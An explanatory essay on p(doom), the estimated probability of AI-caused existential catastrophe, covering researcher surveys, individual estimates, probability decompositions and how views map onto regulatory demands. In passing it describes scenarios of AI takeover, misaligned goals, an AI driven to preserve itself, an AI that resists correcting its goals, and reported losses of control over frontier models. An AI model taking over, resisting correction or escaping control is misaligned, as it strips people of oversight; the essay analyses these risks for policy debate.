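# How differing estimates of p(doom) shape alliances on AI regulation

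## What p(doom) means and what its users want from regulation

P(doom) is a person's subjective probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It measures how strongly the person believes this will happen. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, as insurers do with the risk of a house fire, because there are no past cases. AI researchers and company executives still state such figures in public, from almost zero to almost one, and many of them also press governments for or against laws on AI. One might expect people with a high p(doom) to want to stop AI, people with a low one to want to leave it alone, and alliances to form accordingly. Testing this requires knowing what the numbers mean and what the people who quote them want governments to do.

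The programmer Tim Tyler probably coined the term in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main web forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in sound reasoning. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the world ending from any cause. He suggested that predicting the end of the world wins attention and casts the predictor as a hero. In 2010 he used the term again to warn readers against accepting estimates of doom from an organisation that wanted their donations to prevent it. Few uses of the term are recorded between then and late 2021, when the AI researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion of AI risk.

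The term p(doom) spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and senior figures such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google that year, began to warn of AI's dangers. It spread again in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

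### What a bare number leaves open

Hubinger's statement was more complete than most because it gave both an outcome and a deadline. Even so, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted it correctly and then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years too early. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, quoted it alongside an older figure of Hubinger's, around 80% for "existential risk from AI". The two figures do not necessarily show a large change of mind, because existential risk covers more than the death of everyone and the older figure, as Wright quotes it, has no deadline.

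Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction caused by AI. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more broadly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes disempowerment, a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if nobody dies.

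A commenter on Isaac King's LessWrong essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gave an example of how people can misunderstand each other when they define doom differently. Alice and Bob both think disempowerment is very likely and extinction is unlikely. Alice counts disempowerment as doom and gives 90%. Bob counts only extinction, gives 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge, when he actually expects them to lose control and accepts that for the sake of progress. Their numbers make them seem to disagree about what will happen, when their real disagreement is about values.

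The time frame matters nearly as much. King points out that one speaker may mean the next five or ten years and another the next century or two; the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. Harford cites a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

Then there is the question of whether the speaker assumes that anyone builds the dangerous machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual or economic work humans do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe, then

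p(doom) = p(AGI) × p(doom given AGI).

Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving this century and a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Another thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving and a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Both report a p(doom) of 12%. If a company built AGI next month, the first person's estimate would rise to 60% and the second's to 15%, and they would presumably disagree about what the government should do next.

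Finally, some estimates account for human countermeasures and others don't. Someone who expects governments to rein in AI in time will report a low p(doom), but may want them to do so as much as anyone. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, therefore recommends giving two estimates: the risk if developers build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and techniques, and the overall risk. A commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first estimate could badly overstate the danger, and readers would then quote it as a forecast.

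### One person, several numbers

In an April 2023 post titled "My views on 'doom'", Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, tried to answer the different versions of the question separately. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his list of answers, in which "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

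| Outcome | Probability | How it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through a takeover; 9% through other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia |

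None of these is a probability of extinction. Christiano explained in the comments that by "most humans" he meant more than half. Little of his worry fits the popular picture of a machine that kills everyone. Of the 46 percentage points, 24 involve no AI takeover, and 26 are futures that go permanently wrong although most people survive the decade. A law against runaway AI systems might do nothing about the futures without a takeover. Six days after the post, *The Independent* reported Christiano's view in a headline as a 50% chance of "doom".

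Christiano assumed in these estimates that people will make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. With no effort at all, he thought the 15% for human-built systems would be more like 50%, and he guessed 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely. He also doubted that "no effort" was a coherent condition, since there is no clear line between a company's voluntary precautions and regulation. He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said that he might give 33% one day and 66% another.

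### The number as a badge

Besides finding p(doom) ambiguous, King argues that it has become a "shibboleth", a password by which people worried about AI recognise one another, and that some of them quote a high figure to show that they belong. This makes it easier for outsiders to dismiss all "doomers" as soon as one of them argues badly. King also thinks the term persuades nobody, because most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI may kill everyone odd, and so reject both. Campaigners against nuclear war and climate change mostly didn't use such numbers.

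Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI extinction for two decades and gives one of the highest estimates, agrees with much of this. He compares the number's social role to that of a "weird astrological sign" and notes that people who give the same figure may have very different models of what will happen. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

Other critics doubt that the number means anything. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that no outcome can show an estimate to be mistaken, since a p(doom) of 30% is consistent with AI going well or badly. There is also no collection of similar events to check the estimate against. The essay adds that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic. Wright makes a more political charge, that company leaders cite the danger to justify building the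 technology themselves, claiming that only they can be trusted with it.

The LessWrong post on Yudkowsky's thread favours giving a rough numerical range over words such as "probably" or "very unlikely", because people understand those words differently and a common unit prevents some misunderstandings. Two officials may both call the risk of AI catastrophe "serious" and work together happily until they discover that one meant 1% and the other 50%. Yudkowsky's substitute question still depends on a probability. Commenters asked whose policy he had in mind, and whether "prevent" meant cutting the chance of extinction to 50%, 10% or 1%.

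The charge of vagueness seems fair against a bare number, but much weaker against one like Christiano's, which specifies the outcome and the conditions. Nobody can test the numbers, which counts against using them as evidence about AI, but they may still be decent evidence about the people who give them, and those people form the alliances. The badge objection is more troublesome here, because if people choose a number partly to show which camp they are in, numbers and policy positions will line up even where the number didn't influence the position.

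### Who is asking

Four overlapping groups do most of the arguing. One is the AI safety community, made up of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. It includes Christiano, Yudkowsky and many employees of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It overlaps with the rationalists and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put hundreds of millions of dollars into reducing existential risk from AI.

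The AI ethics community works mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many of its members see talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms. A person can think extinction far-fetched and still want strict rules for the systems in use today, so this community is the clearest exception to the assumption that people with a low p(doom) want light regulation.

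AI company leaders belong in a separate category because several of them give substantial estimates of p(doom) while running the firms that would bear the cost of any law. Outsiders therefore watch them for regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company had put its business interests ahead of its stated fears.

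Opponents of regulation include investors such as Marc Andreessen, who puts p(doom) at zero, and the "effective accelerationists" (e/acc), who want technology to advance as fast as possible. King reports that e/acc supporters usually respond to a p(doom) estimate by saying that somebody made it up.

### What they ask for

The demands, from least to most severe, are disclosure, outside testing, approval before release, a slowdown or pause, and prohibition. Each step restricts developers more, so its supporters need a stronger reason for it. A high p(doom) is one of several such reasons.

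Disclosure rules require a company to publish its safety practices and report dangerous incidents, but leave every decision to the company. Outside testing lets independent experts examine the models, so the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's word. Bills often combine the two. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a US House bill that would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

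Requiring approval before release moves the decision to release a model from the developer to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026, all of which would set up government evaluations and let officials block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest towards this, requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. With only a blocking power, officials must object to stop a release, whereas a licence requires their agreement first.

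A slowdown or pause would affect the development of AI models as well as their release. In a slowdown, companies would build more capable models more slowly, while a pause would temporarily stop them from training such models. Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*, recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 on "pacing the frontier", after which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they wanted the same. Ronacher, a software developer, shared Amodei's observations and most of his concerns but strongly opposed the essay. Gowers reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who turned from mathematics to AI safety just after winning a Fields Medal, expects far more from an international treaty to slow AI development than from anything mathematicians can contribute.

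Prohibition is a ban on building superintelligence that stays in force until stated conditions are met. Senator Bernie Sanders wants such a ban, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prohibition comes last because it has no end date, although it covers less than a pause does. A company that isn't building superintelligence might lose more next year from a six-month halt to all frontier training than from a permanent ban on superintelligence.

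Another dispute, over whether federal rules should override state laws on the same subject (pre-emption), affects all five demands. A federal disclosure law with pre-emption could leave developers freer than before if it cancelled stricter state rules. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

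## How far apart the estimates are

Senators who want to license frontier models and investors who want no new law can both find AI researchers who share their view of the danger. Public estimates of p(doom) run from Marc Andreessen's zero to the 99.9% that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In surveys, the typical AI researcher gives about 5%, and the typical leader of the AI safety community about 25%. Part of that gap reflects real disagreement, and part comes from who answered and how the surveyors worded the question.

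### AI researchers in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey behind many of the figures that newspapers quote. In October 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that somebody will build it, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three questions that asked about extinction more directly.

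| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

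These answers aren't fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet the people who answered the question about control gave the higher median, perhaps because a named mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. In the last row, respondents assumed that the most powerful kind of AI will exist, which should, if anything, raise the risk, but their mean answer was only 9%, against 16.2% for the first question. The format may explain the lower figure, because respondents had to take every point they gave to extinction from one of the other four outcomes.

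Of these researchers, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A researcher's enthusiasm about AI is therefore a fairly poor guide to whether they would worry about extinction.

The estimates did not rise as AI improved. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found a median of 2% for the same outcome.

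### Why the mean is three times the median

For the first question in the table, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. Journalists and campaigners quote both as what AI researchers think, although the mean is more than three times the median.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, while the mean is their sum divided by their number. A few high answers can raise the mean far above the median, as in these ten invented answers: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, the same as in the real survey. The two highest answers account for 120 of the 162 points in the sum. If the person who answered 80% moved to 99%, the mean would rise to 18.1% and the median would stay at 5%.

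Estimates of the probability of disaster are usually lopsided in this way, because someone who disagrees with a typical answer of 5% can go at most five points lower but up to 95 points higher. A reader told that researchers give 16% "on average" may assume that a typical researcher says 16%, but well over half give less than that in the invented example, and probably in the survey too. The median, however, hides the minority at 40% or 80%, who may be the ones who sign letters and lobby governments. The last column of the table is more useful than either average for judging who might join a coalition. It shows that between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the question.

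### Experts against forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 Karger and colleagues brought 88 of them together with experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and asked everyone how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the medians:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
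|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear or biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', although the intervals overlap slightly because the expert groups were small. There were only 15 general experts on existential risk, but their estimates clearly differed from the superforecasters'. Individuals differed much more than groups did. If seven people who answered exactly zero are left out, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

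All four medians are below the 5% from the AI Impacts survey, probably in part because the questions were worded differently. The tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, whereas the main AI Impacts question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline. Wording can't explain the gap between superforecasters and experts, who answered the same question.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The experts know more about the subject, but many chose it because they already thought the danger was serious.

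### The leaders of the safety community

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed the people who were coming. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Half the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

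The question didn't mention AI, so the answers cover every cause of extinction or disempowerment. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most people at such a meeting probably see AI as the main cause, so the group's p(doom) from AI alone may be only a little lower, but the survey doesn't show how much lower.

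Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a much greater danger. Another would not call a future disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's were left alive. Counting disempowerment as well as extinction can change an estimate a great deal. One AI safety researcher who commented on the results put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 9% chance of extinction, so a reporter could accurately give this researcher's p(doom) as either 35% or 9%.

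People who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely seldom make a career of preventing one, so a survey of safety leaders was bound to produce high estimates. Critics of the survey also said that the summit drew mainly on one circle within the safety community and included too few people from groups with bleaker views, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the campaign group PauseAI. Members of the AI ethics community, most of whom would have lowered the figures, are unlikely to attend such an event. If so, the safety community is more divided than the survey suggests, and the wider group of people who work on AI's harms is even more divided.

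People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can be more pessimistic than the specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at such an event at Harvard University. Before it began, their mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, well above the safety leaders' 34%. The study adapted the AI Impacts question, asking people to pick a range instead of writing a number and adding the condition that AI development goes on "unimpeded". Ruling out government intervention in this way would push estimates up, but most of the difference from AI researchers presumably comes from who chose to attend.

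### The 3% who put extinction first

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities. Their team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI-related papers in June and July 2024, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question asked people to write down the "one thing" that most worried them about AI.

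Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Sceptics of existential risk can cite this survey as evidence that extinction is a fringe concern in the field. Its result seems hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, in which a majority gave extinction or something as bad at least a 5% chance.

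The two results are compatible because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability, and neither can be worked out from the other. If a hundred researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was almost certain to spread misinformation widely, all of them might well name misinformation as their greatest worry. The UCL figure would then be zero, and AI Impacts would report a median p(doom) of 5%. If instead three of the hundred put the chance of extinction at 90% and named it as their greatest worry, while the other 97 put it at zero, the UCL figure would be 3% and the median p(doom) would be zero.

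The AI Impacts respondents hold the same combination of views. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. People can also take a danger seriously without ranking it first. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

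The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and put each answer into at most three. They counted "existential risk" separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The "disempowerment" category included an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would count as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition if it were permanent. The five categories add up to 12%, but this is an upper limit because some answers fell into more than one category and others expressed only a vague unease about safety. Even so, existential risk and related concerns could together rival malicious use as the leading worry, depending on which categories are included.

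The UCL team summarized the survey for a general audience in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes further than the data. The survey shows that few researchers put existential risk first, which is useful for deciding what governments should attend to first, but it doesn't show how many think the risk is real.

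About half of the respondents in UCL's survey thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the other respondents. They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are group averages, so the people who worried may not be the same people who wanted speed. But believing that AGI is coming evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same political position.

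### Who answers, and what the question suggests

In 2023, AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that this framing promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. O'Donovan and colleagues also complain that the survey came from an organisation focused on existential risk and treated researchers as if their expertise let them see the future.

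If sceptics decline to answer more often than worried people, the survey results will be too high even if the questions are neutral. Questions that suggest extinction is a real possibility may also make the results too high, even if everybody answers.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its survey didn't mainly attract people with a strong interest in the subject. It paid respondents and told them little about the content before they agreed to take part, so that interest would matter less. Of those who took part, 95% finished, which suggests that few quit after seeing the questions. Only about 10% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners can't have made up most of the sample. Most groups of researchers also responded at similar rates.

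We don't know what the other 85% of the people invited would have said. If all of them would have answered zero, which is unrealistic, only about 7% of those invited, rather than 47%, would have given extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The true figure is probably much closer to the survey's, because people ignore surveys for many ordinary reasons. The UCL survey has the same weakness, with a response rate of 7.6% and no payment, and it acknowledges that its respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

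The effect of wording is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues report that, in a study connected with the 2022 tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of some rare events. Someone given an empty box may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", but choose something like one in a million after seeing examples of very small odds.

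Grace and colleagues accept that something similar could affect AI researchers, though they expect technical training to reduce it. They also note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. This is only weakly reassuring, because people who find AI frightening will tend to think about it more. In policy arguments, the 5% is probably best treated as a sign that many researchers won't rule out catastrophe, since it is poor evidence that they have considered whether the figure should be 5% or 1%.

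*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the first AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, including the surveys and arguments described here, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent opinions would be.

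### Old data in a fast-moving field

The dates of the surveys can also mislead. The forecasting tournament took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The UCL paper is dated March 2026, but its answers come from mid-2024, before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tech Brew (2025) reported on the results in April 2025. A politician who cites the paper in late 2026 as what AI researchers think now is citing opinions more than two years old.

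Opinions may have moved since. In August and September 2025, other researchers interviewed 25 leading figures from frontier AI companies and universities about AI systems that do AI research. Twenty of them called this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers had raised the subject, so the result isn't comparable with answers to UCL's open question. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners, closed before any of the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models, as its lead author noted.

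Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The closest earlier question comes from AI Impacts, which asked in 2023 what speed of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. 35% preferred a slower pace, 27% the current speed and 39% a faster one. The rise from 35% to more than half may not mean that researchers have become much more cautious, because the questions differ. A preference about speed also isn't an estimate of p(doom), since a researcher can want a slowdown to protect jobs or to give regulators time. The mean estimate in the AI Impacts surveys fell between 2022 and 2023, so estimates don't necessarily rise when AI gets better.

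### What individuals have said

Newspapers and campaigners quote individuals more often than surveys. The figures in this table refer to quite different things.

| Person | Estimate | When | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 20% | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI |
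| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Quoted in 2025 | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% or 50% | Quoted in 2025 | Differs between compilations |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Above 95% | Quoted in 2025 | "Doom", with no outcome or deadline given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade |
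| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction |

The wording for Bengio and Amodei comes from quotations in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), neither of which mentions extinction. Hubinger's estimate is among the lowest in the table, below Bengio's, but it refers to the death of every human being within ten years, while Bengio's refers to a catastrophe that could be much less complete. Hubinger's older figure for existential risk was 80%, so he might well go above 20% for Bengio's outcome.

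Hinton's entry shows how unreliable second-hand lists can be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives him 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% and describes it as the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. Both draw on Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates. He may have changed his mind, or the two figures may answer different questions. People sometimes reach one number by their own reasoning and a lower one after allowing for colleagues they respect who disagree, and a list with one number per person can't include both.

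*The AI Risk Spectrum* also includes Christiano's 46% in a list that follows a sentence about the risk of extinction, although he was estimating something broader. The same sentence calls the AI Impacts mean of 14.4% an "extinction risk", but the survey question also counted permanent disempowerment. The document does then warn that such figures are hard to compare.

Christiano's figure is also more than three years old. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). That sounds more urgent than his 2023 post, but it can't be converted into a percentage, so we don't know whether 46% is still his estimate.

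The two most recent figures in the table are among the easiest to interpret because both are for human extinction. Hubinger gave his shortly after a colleague at Anthropic resigned over similar concerns, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Nanda's appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, where he calls a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high". Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more while expecting AI to do more good than harm.

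## Why informed people reach different numbers

A p(doom) estimate usually combines several smaller judgements, such as whether anyone will build a powerful enough AI, whether people will lose control of it, and whether it will then harm them. Two people who disagree moderately about each of these can reach estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds. Much of the gap remains even after people have studied each other's arguments for weeks. Some of the gap comes from how much they trust each other's judgement and what they feel able to say in public.

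### From steps to a number

If a catastrophe needs four things to happen in sequence, its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first has happened, and so on. Someone who gives each step a probability of 0.9 gets 66% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), while someone who gives each step 0.5 gets 6%, and someone who gives each step 0.2 gets 0.16%. The highest result is about 410 times the lowest, although 0.9 is only four and a half times 0.2 and none of these people considers any step certain or impossible.

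*The Economics of p(doom)* (by the economists Growiec and Prettner, 2026) builds its estimate from four probabilities. It starts from "transformative AI", which can, without help, do every economically valuable task better than humans.

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂ is the probability that, if it arrives, it takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
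- p₃ is the probability that, if it takes over, its goals are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p₄ is the probability that an AI which takes over with good goals is not "corrigible", meaning that it will not correct those goals if they later turn out to be wrong.

They combine these as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The first term covers an AI with harmful goals from the start, and the second covers one that starts out well but later does harm. For example, such an AI might run industries whose pollution turns out to be deadly, and resist any change of course. Either case is enough for a catastrophe, so the equation gives a higher figure than a plain chain of four steps. With 0.5 for every input, it gives 19%.

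Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, asks readers to estimate four different probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation stays as it is.

- P(A) is the probability that, within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- P(B) is the probability that, given A, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- P(C) is the probability that, given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
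- P(D) is the probability that, given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. With 0.5 for every input, the formula also gives 19%, close to the 20% that Bengio gave in 2023. So a person can reach roughly his figure without thinking any step more likely than not. Bengio adds that cutting the number of people with access to such an AI by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost the same factor, since B and C each need only one malicious or careless person.

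Both formulas require two steps and at least one of two alternatives. The table compares this form with a plain chain. The probability for Bengio's last step is the chance that defences fail.

| Probability at each step | Four steps in a row | Two required steps and two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.16% | 1.4% |

With two alternatives, the highest result is about 56 times the lowest, instead of 410 times. So a person's p(doom) depends both on how likely they think each step is and on how they think the steps fit together.

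Estimates also depend on which routes to doom people include. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover, and acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Christiano's estimate is 46%, but 24 percentage points of that involve no takeover, so their equation would count those points as zero. Bengio includes deliberate misuse as statement B.

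Growiec and Prettner also chose inputs to match the estimates of several well-known people, though they warn readers not to treat the inputs as those people's views. The set that matches Amodei's estimate has a takeover probability of 0.3, a misalignment probability of 0.3 and a p₄ of 0.5, for a total of 20%. The set that matches Elon Musk's has a takeover probability of 0.8 but only 0.1 for each of the other two, for a total of 15%. In both sets, transformative AI is certain. If takeover were also certain, the first estimate would rise to 65% and the second only to 19%. Someone with the first set of inputs would be counting on humans to stay in control, while someone with the second would expect humans to lose control to an AI that would probably treat them well.

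### Can splitting a risk make it look smaller?

A common objection to multiplying the probabilities of separate steps is that almost any outcome looks unlikely once it is split into enough of them. Rationalists call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who thinks each of ten steps is practically certain may still hesitate to put any of them above 90%, and ten steps at 90% give a combined probability of 35%.

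People can also forget that each probability in a multi-step estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened. If an AI has taken over the world's main decisions, its developers' safeguards have presumably failed, and the estimated probability that its goals are harmful should reflect that. Someone who uses their figure for AI in general will probably underestimate this probability. Leaving out other routes to the same catastrophe also lowers the total.

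People who are unsure of their inputs can also get the wrong total by averaging each step before multiplying. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be very hard or very easy to keep safe. If it is hard, each step in a chain of four has a probability of 0.9, and if it is easy, each has a probability of 0.2. The average for each step is 0.55, and multiplying four of those gives 9%. The person should instead average the two totals, 66% and 0.16%, which gives 33%. Bengio recommends averaging the whole product like this.

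Splitting a risk into steps can also raise the estimate. A pessimist could list ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each a 90% chance, and conclude that the chance of doom is about 65%. The method tends to make whichever outcome is split up look unlikely, so readers should check whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to safety. The steps are still useful for finding where two people disagree, even if neither believes the final figure.

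### Whether people will react in time

Some of the lowest estimates come from people who think the underlying danger is high. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Lex Fridman that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that he was optimistic because the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). If he is right, the stronger response partly offsets the greater danger. Someone who puts the underlying risk at 50% and the chance that people avert catastrophe at 80% has a p(doom) of 10%. Bengio's formula assumes unchanged regulation, so it leaves out much of the response Pichai expects.

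Pessimists also disagree about whether the world could prevent a catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes people who think it can't from people who think it can but won't. According to the page, if most high estimates reflect the second view but the public assumes they reflect the first, the estimates could become a self-fulfilling prophecy because people would conclude that nothing would help.

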